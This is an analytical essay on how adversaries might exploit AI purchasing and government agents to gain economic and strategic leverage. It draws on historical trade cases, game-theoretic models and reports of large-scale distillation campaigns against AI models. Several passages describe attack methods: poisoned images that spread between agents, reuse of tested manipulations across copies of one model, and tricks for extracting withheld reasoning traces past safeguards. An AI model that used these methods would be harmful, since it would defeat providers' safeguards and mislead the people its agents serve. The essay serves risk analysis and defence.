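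Control of a scarce input is the most direct form of leverage. A threat not to sell works when the buyer has little or no substitute. Clayton and colleagues give the example of photolithography machines from the Dutch company ASML, which China needs for advanced chips and can't yet replace. A threat not to buy is weaker when the seller has other buyers, and sanctions on Russian oil and gas have had less effect than their designers hoped because China and India kept buying. The leverage a shortage gives also depends on politics. In the model of *Tradeable Import Certificates for Strategic Supply Security* (2026), the outcome of a trade crisis depends on the political pressure from shortages and lost export markets, and a defending country does better if it has a strong norm of resisting coercion. The remedy for a shortage is new mines, factories or suppliers, which can take years to establish.

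A buyer can become dependent on one supplier without making any decision that looks like a mistake. The economist Albert Hirschman, writing during the Second World War about Germany's hold over its neighbours, argued that a country's dependence on trade is determined by how well it could substitute if the trade stopped. Small dependencies can also add up. *A Framework for Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) traces a dominant country's power to its ability to coordinate threats across many economic relationships. A radio supplier that could also cut off a ministry's fuel and software can make a stronger threat than three separate companies could.

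The same economists give a good reason to expect bounded losses. Targets that foresee a threat adapt to it, for example by producing more at home, which weakens the threat before anyone makes it. But this requires someone to foresee the threat, and a purchasing agent that handles one contract at a time doesn't see the overall pattern. Neither does the buyer the supplier is exploiting, if all its reports show good prices.

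### Three cases

Suppose a consumer's agent overpays by three dollars for a second-hand lamp, roughly the difference a weaker agent made in *Project Deal*. The consumer can buy her next lamp elsewhere on the usual terms, and a three-dollar refund would fully compensate her. Under the test, the overpayment is only a loss, not a shift of power. A million such overpayments are still only financial losses if the money goes to thousands of unconnected sellers.

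Suppose hundreds of firms let their agents choose a supplier for an industrial component, and nearly all of them end up with one company that answers to a hostile state. The next time that state has a dispute with the firms' own, the company can threaten to stop deliveries. If finding another supplier would take two years, this is a clear shift of power that no refund would undo. The threat would give the company little power if it sold something easy to replace, such as office chairs.

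It is less clear that anyone has exploited the agents. A firm that saves money on a reliable component might have chosen the same supplier with full information, because most of the danger falls on the country rather than the firm. The agents would then have done what their principals wanted. The supplier did exploit them if it lied, for example about who owns it or how easily they could switch later. Making agents harder to fool would therefore fix only part of the problem, and the rest would need a government that monitors total dependence. *Tradeable Import Certificates for Strategic Supply Security* takes this approach, with a government setting targets in advance to prevent coercion while restricting trade as little as possible.

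In the third case, an agent for a small state signs a forty-year exclusive contract for a port or for the output of a mine. Even at a fair price, the contract gives its holder leverage. The state can't bring in another port operator if the first one raises its charges, and the operator can see what passes through. In the mineral case, much of the new leverage may be over third countries, which have to ask the contract's holder for supplies. Governments do break contracts, and the state could seize the port back, but it would have to consider how an adversary that has grown stronger since the signing might respond. This case passes the test more clearly than either of the others, but it requires a government to let an AI agent sign such a contract.

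### The Soviet grain purchases of 1972

In July and August 1972, six US companies separately agreed to sell more than 400 million bushels of wheat to Exportkhleb, the Soviet Union's trading agency, for about $700 million. That was about 30% of average annual US wheat production, according to *The Russian Wheat Deal* (Luttrell, 1973), an analysis for the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. Newspapers called the purchases "the great grain robbery". Exportkhleb knew how much it intended to buy in total, while each company knew only about its own sale.

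The US government was paying for part of the wheat. To keep US grain competitive abroad, the Department of Agriculture aimed for a fixed export price and paid exporters the difference between that and the domestic price. As large orders pushed up the domestic price, the subsidy on each bushel rose too. Exporters could also choose which day to register for the subsidy, and they tended to choose days when it was high. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reports in *Exporters' Profits On Sales Of U.S. Wheat To Russia* that the department had budgeted $67 million for the year and paid $316 million, on nearly twice the expected volume of exports.

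Soviet purchases directly accounted for only part of that cost, because other countries bought about 53% of the subsidised bushels. If the subsidy had been the same on every bushel, roughly $150 million would have gone towards Soviet wheat, but the rates changed daily, so the true figure could be well above or below that.

The exporters did not make large profits on their sales to Exportkhleb either. Five of the six let the GAO examine their records, and their results on the main type of wheat ranged from a profit of 2 cents a bushel to a loss of 1.9 cents, on an average price of $1.61. The sixth, Louis Dreyfus, refused. The auditors found no sign that the companies had used inside knowledge of Soviet plans, since they had neither stocked up on wheat beforehand nor held out for high prices. On later sales to other customers, the GAO found possible profits of up to 53 cents a bushel. A good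 part of the subsidy on the Soviet wheat therefore seems to have reached the buyer as a low price.

Luttrell thought much of the criticism relied on hindsight. In mid-August 1972, traders were pricing wheat for delivery the following May at $1.85 a bushel, but the price turned out to be more than $2.70. Bad harvests elsewhere and a collapse in the production of Peruvian fish meal, an animal feed, pushed prices up in ways few people foresaw. The government had spent two decades paying to get rid of surplus wheat, and the Department of Agriculture claimed that the sales had saved the Treasury a net $457 million. Luttrell thought the real fault lay in the price supports that had created the surplus.

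His argument works better for food prices than for the subsidy. Officials could have noticed that one customer was buying an enormous amount of wheat without predicting Peruvian fishing. Exporters were already reporting their positions to the Commodity Exchange Authority, another agency inside the Department of Agriculture, and the GAO concluded that with proper coordination and enforcement these reports could have alerted the subsidy officials. An informed US government might well have sold the wheat anyway, but probably with a smaller subsidy. By that standard, the Soviet Union did exploit its sellers' ignorance, though it gained less from doing so than the headlines suggested.

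The sales did not shift power to the Soviet Union, because it did not get better terms the next time. The US government ended the subsidy in September 1972, within three months of the first sales, though it kept the authority to restore it (GAO, 1976). From September 1973, it made exporters report their sales every week. These reports had many faults, and a later review, *Agricultural Export Reporting Issues*, found that they had not worked as an early warning. The Soviet Union made further large purchases in 1974 and 1975, and GAO's *Issues Surrounding the Management of Agricultural Exports* (1977) still called for fundamental improvements. By then, however, the two governments had a long-term agreement in force, under which the Soviet Union paid the market price at the time of purchase. According to a 1989 GAO report, the large surprise purchases that had disrupted the market did not recur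 during the agreement's seven years, which ended in September 1983.

In January 1980 the United States tried to use grain as leverage by suspending shipments to the Soviet Union above the 8 million tons it had committed to supply. This didn't work very well. *Suspension of Grain Sales to Soviet Union* (GAO, 1981) reports that the suspension was difficult to monitor and that the shortfall was substantially offset. According to another GAO report, the US government took over contracts that exporters could no longer fulfil and resold them at a provisional loss of about $475 million, more than the whole subsidy bill of 1972. Wheat has many sellers and many buyers, so neither side could do much harm by refusing to trade.

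The 1972 purchases therefore transferred money, and perhaps also gave the Soviet government an advantage for a season. The wheat arrived when the Soviet harvest was poor, and a refund in dollars would not have reflected how much avoiding a shortage mattered to the government. But that advantage ended once the wheat had been eaten. The result might have been different if the US had sold something only it could supply, or if its officials had let the subsidy run for years.

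### What governments and firms let agents decide

An agent can give away only what someone has authorised it to give. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) makes the legal point that a delegate exercises a right its principal already holds and gains no new right. An agent's authority therefore cannot exceed its principal's, and in practice most principals delegate much less than they could.

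Albania seemed to be an exception in September 2025, when Prime Minister Edi Rama announced that Diella, a chatbot on the government's online services portal, would manage and award all public tenders, as the Greek site Reporter.gr reported in *Ράμα*. Parliament approved a government with Diella as a minister, but a year later the chatbot's role in tenders was still unclear. The head of the procurement agency said the project was still in development and its technical specifications had only just been written, according to the Uruguayan newspaper El País in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*. Prosecutors were meanwhile investigating the agency that built Diella over allegations of rigged tenders, but had found no sign that anyone had used the chatbot to rig them.

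Rama has since given up the original promise. He presented a new procurement system in late 2026, when work on building it was about to begin. The Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar* said that technology would support every step but people would still make the decisions. Rama also introduced a second AI system, Gjoni, and said that anyone with concerns could check the process by hand, "contrary to what was said at the beginning", as quoted in Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*. The planned work still includes setting spending limits and evaluating bids. A supplier who could mislead the software at those steps might gain a lot, even if a person made the final decision.

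US intelligence agencies are also keeping formal decisions with people for now. The CIA plans to give its analysts AI "coworkers" for drafting and editing, and its deputy director, Michael Ellis, said they will not do the analysts' thinking for them, according to the trade publication ExecutiveBiz. The Defense Intelligence Agency has put a language model on a top-secret network and wants to automate more of its reporting. Ellis expects AI to be "an autonomous mission partner" within ten years, with officers managing teams of agents. Because these systems handle secrets and shape advice, an adversary could try to extract the secrets or distort the advice. But under these plans the systems have no authority to sign a contract or concede a point in a negotiation.

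Companies such as Walmart have gone furthest in letting AI agents make binding deals. These are small supply contracts, usually made within approval rules. A supplier who deceived one of these agents would get a better price on a small order, which would give it far less power than control of a port.

Agents can decide more than their formal authority suggests. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, reviewed research and interviewed 14 practitioners in security, intelligence and AI. They found that as agents prove useful, the people supervising them read the results less critically, lose track of what the agents have done, and gradually hand over decisions they never meant to delegate. This is expert judgement and doesn't show how often officials approve a bad contract because a machine recommended it. But it suggests looking at cases where, for example, an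 official with formal authority signs forty contracts a day on an agent's advice and may be leaving most of the judgement to the agent.

Agents currently lack the authority to hand over most of the more dangerous items on the list. Information and access are exceptions, because an agent needs both to be useful, even as an adviser. Dependence is another, because it can build up through thousands of small purchases that nobody thought worth reviewing.

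### Unequal agents

In the cases discussed so far, power shifted because an adversary exploited a particular agent. Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026) describe in *Agentic Inequality* how power could also shift without deception. They use the term for disparities in power and outcomes that arise because some people and organisations have no agents, fewer agents or worse ones. They write mainly about individuals and firms, but expect similar dynamics between states.

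Availability means having a working agent and the money, skills and language support to run it. Quality includes the agent's intelligence, speed and reliability, the tools and data it can reach, and its temperament, since an aggressive manner that helps in haggling may hurt customer service. Quantity matters because many agents can try different approaches to a task at the same time.

Earlier technologies also favoured the rich, but Sharp and colleagues see two differences. Someone with a thousand agents has something closer to a workforce than to a better tool. Agents also interact directly with each other, so one side's better agent can leave the other side worse off, which a better spreadsheet usually doesn't do. Large firms might also pull further ahead as their private data improves their agents, better agents attract more users, and those users supply more data. A government might export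 only weaker versions of its country's best agents, much as some governments already restrict exports of advanced chips.

A better agent does not in itself give its principal leverage, because it may only make better use of the outside options the principal already has. But scale can change those options, since a firm that can ask five hundred suppliers for quotes will usually have a better fallback than one that can ask five. Repaying what a weaker agent lost last year does not remove this kind of advantage, because the same two agents will negotiate again next year. The weaker side would need an equally good agent, which is much easier to obtain than a second port.

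The paper's main counterargument to its own case is that capable agents, if they become cheap and widely available, could give ordinary people help that only the wealthy can now afford, and let small firms do work that used to need a large staff. Consumers' agents could compare prices, flag deceptive offers and negotiate. Above some level of quality, better agents may bring little extra benefit for everyday tasks, and adding more agents of the same kind brings diminishing returns because they tend to produce the same answers. Some studies have found that AI tools help less experienced workers most, but Sharp and colleagues doubt that this will hold for agents that run whole processes with little human input.

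Pattison and colleagues argue that delegation would shift power towards individuals and away from the platforms that now set the terms. Agents that can move a user's business from one service to another make switching easier, which gives the user a better outside option. The platforms know this too, and current law and terms of service give them wide freedom to block outside agents.

Neither paper measures which effect is larger. Sharp and colleagues describe automated negotiation as largely unmeasured and call for controlled contests between free and premium agents. *Project Deal* was a small contest of that kind. Most people with the weaker agent didn't notice, which weakens the hope that people will simply switch to a better one.

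## How many small losses can reach one adversary

In *Project Deal*, a weaker agent cost its user roughly $2.50 on each second-hand item. Suppose every one of a million agents loses that much on each of 100 deals a year, for a total of $250 million. A hostile state that received all of it could buy a mine, or a small manufacturer that is a ministry's only backup supplier. If a thousand competing sellers split it instead, the users lose just as much, but each seller gets only $250,000, and probably none gains any leverage over a government.

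Small losses therefore add up to a shift of power only if many agents have the same weakness and the proceeds reach one actor. The adversary's yearly gain is

$$G = N \times n \times \ell \times s,$$

where $N$ is the number of agents with the weakness, $n$ is the number of deals each makes in a year, $\ell$ is the average loss per deal, and $s$ is the share of the losses that reaches the adversary. Bargaining experiments measure $\ell$. They give little idea of $N$ and none of $s$, because the experimenters decide who trades with whom.

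### Getting the proceeds to one recipient

An adversary would find it hard to make $s$ large. To collect the whole $250 million directly, it would have to be on the other side of 100 million deals. At *Project Deal*'s mean price of about $20, that is $2 billion of trade a year, so the adversary would need to run a large retailer or marketplace, and regulators and competitors watch companies of that size. If each negotiation also costs the adversary $1 in computing, its gain falls by 40%.

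An intermediary could collect the money less visibly. Suppose the thousand sellers rent their negotiating agents from one company, which charges a fifth of the extra profit. The company receives $50 million without selling anything to consumers. It may also keep the transcripts of all 100 million negotiations, which an intelligence service might value more than the fee.

Exploiters can also compete away each other's gains. The ministry's radios cost 60 to make, and the deceived agent would buy them at 95. If a second supplier knows the same trick, it can offer 94, and a price war could then push the price down towards 60. The ministry would get a good price even though its agent is still gullible. This only works if the agent compares offers. Shopping agents in Microsoft Research's simulated market often took the first offer they received. Sellers facing such agents would compete on speed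 instead, spending part of their gains on faster systems. An adversary keeps most of what it takes only if it has few real competitors, for example because it secretly owns several of the suppliers or because nobody else knows the trick.

Unlike money, a secret can be held in full by everyone who learns it. A thousand sellers have to divide $250 million between them, but three unfriendly states can all know the ministry's deadline.

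### One flaw in a thousand agencies

Suppose 1,000 government agencies each rely on an AI agent, and an adversary has a 1% chance each year of compromising any given agent. If these chances are independent, the adversary compromises an average of ten agents a year. Now suppose all 1,000 agents run on the same model, and the 1% is the yearly chance that the adversary finds a flaw that compromises them all. The average is still ten a year, but the adversary compromises no agents in 99 years out of 100 and all 1,000 in the remaining year. The table also includes a mixed arrangement, with five unrelated models that each serve 200 agencies.

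| Arrangement | Average number that fall | Chance that at least one falls | Chance that at least 200 fall | Chance that all fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 independent agents | 10 | 99.996% | practically zero | practically zero |
| Five unrelated models | 10 | 4.9% | 4.9% | 1 in 10 billion |
| One shared model | 10 | 1% | 1% | 1% |

If every compromised agency costs the government the same amount, the three arrangements are equally expensive in the long run. They differ when the adversary's leverage depends on how many agencies it can reach at once. If an adversary can mislead ten purchasing systems, the government can still buy through the others, but an adversary that can mislead all 1,000 during a crisis might interrupt supplies of fuel or medicine.

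Sharing a model is safer, however, if the adversary needs to compromise only one agency, for example because each agency gives access to a network that all of them use. With independent agents, the adversary is then almost certain to get in each year, whereas with a shared model its chance is 1%. Using five models makes it extremely unlikely that every agency is compromised, but it raises the chance of losing at least 200 agencies from 1% to almost 5%. Whether a government should mix its models therefore depends on how many agencies an adversary must compromise to do serious harm.

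Officials would also struggle to learn from a shared model's record. If the agents share one flaw, there is a 90% chance of ten years without an incident, so officials could infer very little from a clean decade. With independent agents, they would see some compromises almost every year and could study them.

The 1% is unlikely to stay fixed either. A flaw that works on 1,000 agencies is worth more than one that works on a single agency, so adversaries will spend more looking for it. Wang and colleagues tried only about 60 versions of the opponent's instructions in their search, and an adversary could reuse the best version against every copy of the same target.

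Defenders also benefit from scale, because one repair can protect every copy. In the opening example, the agents together lose about $685,000 a day, so a provider that fixes the flaw within a week keeps the total below $5 million. With 1,000 separately built agents, someone would have to find and fix 1,000 separate flaws. The ability to repair every copy at once is a good reason to expect limited financial losses, but it is less reassuring for secrets, which an adversary can copy before the repair and keep afterwards. It also depends on one company controlling all the copies. Anyone can download GPT-OSS-120B, for example, and OpenAI can't update the copies that other people run.

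### Whether different models fail alike

Agencies may end up with the same model even if nobody wants them to. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) analyses a similar choice. In its model, two firms hire from the same pool of candidates, and each can rank them with its own recruiters or with a shared algorithm that is more accurate than either firm's recruiters. Each firm can do better by adopting the algorithm whatever the other does, yet the two firms together may hire worse people than if both had kept their recruiters. This happens because firms that use the same ranking make the same mistakes, which separate recruiters would not.

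The model doesn't include an attacker, so it doesn't directly support the worry about exploitation, but it helps explain why the market might not correct the problem. An agency that picks the best available AI model has little reason to consider how its choice adds to the damage from a flaw that hundreds of other agencies would share.

Buying from several companies helps less than the number of vendors suggests, because different models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models guessing at random among three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them on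 different designs, so a mixed set of models may become less independent as models improve.

Still, models that make the same mistakes in an exam won't necessarily fall for the same supplier. The bargaining experiments suggest that some models are much easier to manipulate than others. For instance, the strange arguments that Huang, Payne and colleagues generated worked far more often on a small model than on larger ones. A better test would take the arguments that work best on one leading model and try them, unchanged, on other leading models.

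### Agents that pass the problem on

In these examples, the adversary has to reach each agent directly. Agents that exchange messages could reach some of the others for it, and Hammond and colleagues count such network effects among the main risk factors in multi-agent systems.

Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) simulated the process in *Agent Smith*, with up to a million agents that chat in random pairs and remember images they have seen. An attacker alters one image so that an agent that stores it misbehaves and also shows it to others. Let $c$ be the share of agents that carry the image. It changes according to

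$$\frac{dc}{dt}=\frac{\beta c(1-c)}{2}-\gamma c,$$

where $\beta$ is the chance that a carrier infects a healthy agent when it shows the image, and $\gamma$ is the chance that a carrier recovers in a given round. The division by two reflects the fact that only one agent in each pair shows an image. The infection spreads if $\beta$ is more than twice $\gamma$, and otherwise it dies out.

The equation also helps assess the objection that using a mix of models limits spread. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.8 and $\gamma$ is 0.1. If every agent is vulnerable, the infection settles at 75% of them. If half the agents run a model that ignores the image, it settles at 25% of the whole population, and if fewer than a quarter are vulnerable, it dies out. Halving the number of vulnerable agents cuts the number of infected agents by two thirds, so mixing models can help more in a connected network than among isolated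 agents. The benefit disappears if the same image works on every model.

The agents in *Agent Smith* used models that are now old. Real agents also don't chat with random strangers, and many connect through a few marketplaces and software platforms. A planted message could spread faster through one of these hubs, but a defender could also filter it there.

A message that spreads between agents appeals to an exploiter because it can name the beneficiary. A false endorsement of one supplier, repeated from agent to agent, would exploit a weakness that many buyers share and send their money to that supplier.

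Criminals already reach many victims by breaking into one shared supplier. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how a suspected affiliate of the extortion group ShinyHunters broke into a provider of business software and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. The attacker's own AI agents did nearly all the work. The case shows how one supplier's failure can give a single actor the secrets of hundreds of organisations, although it didn't involve exploiting the victims' agents.

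### Distillation

The closest real case of many small extractions reaching a few strategic competitors is distillation, in which a developer sends a strong AI model many questions and trains its own model to reproduce the answers. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. The dispute is about rivals who do it on a large scale without permission. These rivals particularly want reasoning traces, the step-by-step working that a model writes before it answers.

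Three US companies made public complaints in February 2026. In a memo to a committee of the House of Representatives, OpenAI said the Chinese company DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on US laboratories and was using new methods to evade its defences, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). The News quoted a passage of the memo about accounts, associated with DeepSeek employees, that hid where their requests came from.

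Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on the day of OpenAI's memo, describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at the reasoning of Google's Gemini models. Google said it recognised the attack in real time and protected the reasoning traces. Google wrote of private companies and researchers "all over the world", but Mahmood cited the publication in testimony to the House committee as evidence that Google had accused Chinese companies.

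Anthropic gave more detail eleven days later. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is fewer than 700 exchanges per account on average, which a busy programmer might also reach. In September, Anthropic reported further campaigns and named seven Chinese companies:

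| Company | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not named | over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million, in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | not named | over 3.4 million, in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | not named | over 400,000, in 20 days of March and April |
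| MiniMax | over 13 million | no figure |
| SenseTime | not named | no figure |

The September figures add up to about 190 million exchanges, more than ten times the February total. These are Anthropic's own counts of what it detected, so better detection may explain part of the increase.

None of the three companies had publicly replied to Anthropic's first accusations by the time TechInformed reported them. The News noted that DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, also hadn't immediately responded to questions from Reuters about OpenAI's memo.

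The US government has since taken the companies' side. ASIS International reported that White House official Michael Kratsios singled out China in a memo on foreign distillation campaigns. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory about Chinese companies that distil American models on a large scale. The agencies named six companies, including StepFun, which Anthropic's reports do not mention, and judged that the Chinese government was probably aware of these six companies' campaigns.

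### How distillation differs from exploiting an agent

In most of these exchanges, the person using Claude works for the rival laboratory and gets what they asked for, so nobody has tricked an agent into a bad deal for its principal. The exchange harms Anthropic, which sells the service and would have refused this customer. The deception happens mainly at registration, through false identities and stolen payment cards.

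Attempts to extract Claude's reasoning traces are closer to exploitation, because Anthropic has set Claude up to withhold them. Claude instead returns a coded reference, which Anthropic's system can look up later. Moonshot saved these references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into the full text. DeepSeek used the same method. Another laboratory sent more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting the reasoning. Most failed, but the laboratory then used the successful techniques in a larger campaign. It practised on a commercial product much as the opponent did in the bargaining experiments, and the practice helped because every conversation runs on a copy of the same model.

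Much distillation is also ordinary paid use. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, describes most of it as fairly benign work in which developers pay for a model's help in cleaning and improving their own data. His team did something similar to build the open model Olmo 3, using supercomputer time and cloud credits it received for research. AI companies have long banned using their outputs to build competing models, but Lambert points out that they took no action against smaller developers who did so. In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, Beren (2026) also doubts that Chinese laboratories are doing anything fundamentally different from Western ones. Fortune (2026) observed that it is hard to say where industry standard practice begins.

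Even the security agencies list bulk purchases of premium subscriptions among the methods. A team of developers that shares a paid subscription breaches the provider's terms, but the provider still receives money for it. The owners of the stolen payment cards and access keys that Anthropic describes, however, may have paid for the exchanges without knowing.

### How the exchanges reached a few companies

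Intermediaries collected much of the data. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the laboratories used resellers known as "transfer stations", which run large pools of fraudulent accounts. One such network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. Some resellers secretly saved their customers' conversations and sold the transcripts. SenseTime trained on transcripts bought from such vendors, and Anthropic believes that MiniMax set up a reseller through a shell company to harvest conversations. A person who used one of these services to fix some code lost almost nothing, but a buyer of the transcripts received the work of many thousands of such people.

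According to Anthropic, Xiaomi may have extended a free trial of one of its models to gather more conversations from developers abroad. It then replayed those conversations through Claude to produce training data.

The campaigns also test whether one patch can protect every copy. Closing accounts didn't stop the extraction for long. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. MiniMax also adapted quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

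Changes to the model did more. Claude now summarises its reasoning, which makes stolen transcripts less useful. With Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic also stopped new accounts from editing the text that comes before that reasoning, a common way to extract it. Zhipu gave up on extracting cyber skills from an earlier Fable model after Anthropic's safeguards weakened its results, but then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another US company's leading model, whose safeguards its staff judged weaker. Anthropic's safeguards protected every copy of Fable, but the variety of models on the market gave Zhipu other targets, as it would any adversary that wants a capability and doesn't care who supplies it.

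Distillation may also make models less varied than they appear. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert explains that some Chinese models say they are Claude because they were trained on extracted reasoning. The same training might also pass on weaknesses in bargaining, though that is only a guess.

A more direct problem is that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some customers' requests to Claude and passed off its answers as their own models' work. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in ten days. A firm that used Claude to negotiate and Moonshot's Kimi to check the result could have been using Claude for both.

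### How much the companies gained

Anthropic argues that the Chinese laboratories' rapid progress depends in significant part on what they extracted from US models. It also says that distillation brought significant gains in its own research with fewer exchanges than these laboratories collected, but it doesn't say how large the gains were. Anthropic is the injured party, and it has long supported restrictions on chip exports to China, which it says distillation undermines.

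The security agencies go further and call distillation the core of the Chinese companies' strategy. They base this on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which are better evidence of how much the companies wanted the data than of how much it helped them.

Some of the advisory's details are also doubtful. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025, and OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August of that year. The agencies also write that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Lambert thinks the timing makes it unlikely that Fable 5 influenced K3, and Anthropic describes only one attempt on Fable, by Zhipu.

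Lambert's own estimates are more moderate. Assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens (the word fragments in which language models process text) per exchange, he estimated that the exchanges Anthropic attributed to Moonshot and MiniMax in February came to 150–400 billion tokens. One stage of Olmo 3's training used 20 billion, so this was enough to make a real difference to the later stages of training. He considered DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible. That was reasonable in February, but Anthropic later counted about eighty times as many in two weeks of July, though some were probably customers' requests that DeepSeek had passed on.

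He also argues that distillation is becoming less important. Developers now get more of a model's ability from reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and learns from its own attempts. Another model's answers can't replace that practice. Distillation helps most when a laboratory enters a field where it has little experience, and even then a lot of work remains. The strongest model is often not the best one to distil from. Beren agrees that the Chinese laboratories would not suffer much if distillation stopped.

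Measuring a laboratory's progress after it loses access would be the best way to settle this disagreement. The gap between the two countries is weak evidence either way. Just Security puts China about seven months behind the United States on average since 2023, although the United States has around 74% of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China has 14%. Distillation may explain part of how China stays close with much less computing power, but more efficient methods could explain it too.

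The gain, whatever its size, is the kind that can shift power, because paying Anthropic for the exchanges would not remove what the models have learned. A government that can switch to a good Chinese model has less to fear from a US threat to cut off access to American ones. If distillation keeps Chinese models a few months closer to the frontier, it weakens that threat.

The gains did not go to a single adversary, though. Alibaba accounts for about 80% of the exchanges in Anthropic's September figures, but the companies compete with one another. The US agencies claim only that the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns, not that it directed them. Several of the companies also publish their models for anyone to download, which spreads the benefits further. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports that Thinking Machines, a US laboratory, used data generated by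 Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in an early stage of training its own model, Inkling. Some of what Moonshot learned from Claude may therefore have helped one of Anthropic's American competitors.

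## How a gain today can improve the next bargain

When one rival collects the proceeds of many exploited agents, the harm may grow or shrink over time, depending on whether each gain makes the next one easier or harder to get. *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon, 1996) analyzes this problem for two states that bargain over territory. Its main result depends on a single number, the rate at which extra resources improve a state's odds in a war. The paper does not cover AI agents, but a similar rate should exist for losses through them, although nobody has measured it.

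### Two states and a resource that brings strength

In the model, state 1 holds a share $x$ of some resource, between 0 and 1, and state 2 holds the rest. The resource is valuable in itself and also helps its owner fight. Each round goes as follows:

1. State 1 demands a new division, $x_t$.
2. State 2 accepts it or goes to war.
3. If state 2 accepts, both sides enjoy their shares and the next round starts from the new division. If it fights, state 1 wins with probability $p(x_{t-1})$, the winner keeps everything for good, and both sides pay the cost of the war.

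The odds of winning depend on the previous division, because state 1 hasn't yet had time to turn its latest gain into military strength. If state 2 concedes, state 1 gets that time and enters the next round stronger.

The discount factor $\delta$ is the value of a benefit next round relative to the same benefit now. With $\delta = 0.9$, a state values next round's benefits at 90% of this round's, and owning the whole resource forever is worth 10 times what it yields in one round. State 2's cost of war is $c$, and $c = 1$ is equal to what the whole resource yields in one round.

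State 2 compares the value of fighting now with the value of accepting. If it is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares only about the average outcome, state 1 can demand the $x_t$ that makes the two equal:

$$\frac{1-p(x_{t-1})}{1-\delta}-c=(1-x_t)+\delta\left(\frac{1-p(x_t)}{1-\delta}-c\right).$$

The left side is the value of fighting now. The right side is state 2's share this round plus the discounted value of fighting next round at worse odds. State 2 can't expect anything better next round, because state 1 will again leave it with just enough to prefer peace.

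In the simplest case, a state's chance of winning equals its share, and the two states start from an even split. Fighting is worth $0.5 \times 10 - 1 = 4$ to state 2. If state 1 demands 0.51, accepting is worth $0.49 + 0.9 \times (4.9 - 1)$, which is also 4, so state 2 accepts. If state 1 demands 0.60, accepting is worth only 3.1, so state 2 fights. State 1 therefore takes an extra 0.01. The same calculation holds in each later round, so state 1 keeps taking 0.01, and after 50 rounds state 2 has nothing left.

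Peace depends on $p(x)$ being continuous, meaning it has no sudden jumps. A small enough concession then changes the odds only slightly, so there is always some demand that state 2 will barely tolerate. State 1 prefers making that demand to starting a war, because war wastes resources and state 1 keeps what peace saves. If $p(x)$ jumps at some point, for example at a river that protects a capital, even a tiny concession may weaken state 2 so much that it would rather fight.

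Fearon calls this series of small gains "salami tactics". Each slice has size $c(1-\delta)^2$, so state 1 can take larger slices when war is more costly for state 2 and smaller ones when state 2 cares more about the future. State 2 resists more here than it would over a resource with no military value. If the odds always stayed at one half, state 1 could take 0.10 in the first round, ten times as much, but nothing after that.

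States have expanded in this way. *Salami Tactics* (2021) describes how the United States took Florida in the early nineteenth century and how Russia expanded into Georgia and Ukraine two centuries later. It finds that the tactic is most appealing when retaliation would be costly, reversal is unlikely, the grab is easy, the victim's fear of further grabs can be calmed, and there is more to gain. A supplier that exploits a purchasing agent meets several of these conditions. The agent may sign a contract before any official looks at it, and leaving a supplier over a few percent can cost more than it saves. The comparison is weakest on reversal, because replacing an agent is much easier than retaking a province.

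### When a small loss fades and when it grows

Fearon also considers cases in which a state's chance of winning rises more slowly or more quickly than its share. He uses the line

$$p(x)=\frac{1-b}{2}+bx,$$

and keeps the result between 0 and 1. Equal shares always give equal odds, and $b$ is the slope. If state 1's share rises from 0.5 to 0.6, its chance of winning rises to 55% when $b$ is 0.5 and to 65% when $b$ is 1.5. Fearon calls conditions with $b$ below 1 defence-dominant and those with $b$ above 1 offence-dominant.

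Putting this line into the earlier equation gives a rule for how the division changes from round to round:

$$x_t=A+Bx_{t-1},$$

$$A=\frac{\tfrac{1}{2}(1-b)(1-\delta)+c(1-\delta)^2}{1-\delta+\delta b},\qquad B=\frac{b}{1-\delta+\delta b}.$$

If $b$ isn't 1, only one division stays the same from round to round, at $\tfrac{1}{2}+c(1-\delta)/(1-b)$. Each round multiplies the distance from that division by $B$. If $B$ is below 1, which happens exactly when $b$ is below 1, the distance shrinks and the states settle there. If $B$ is above 1, the distance grows, so the division is a tipping point.

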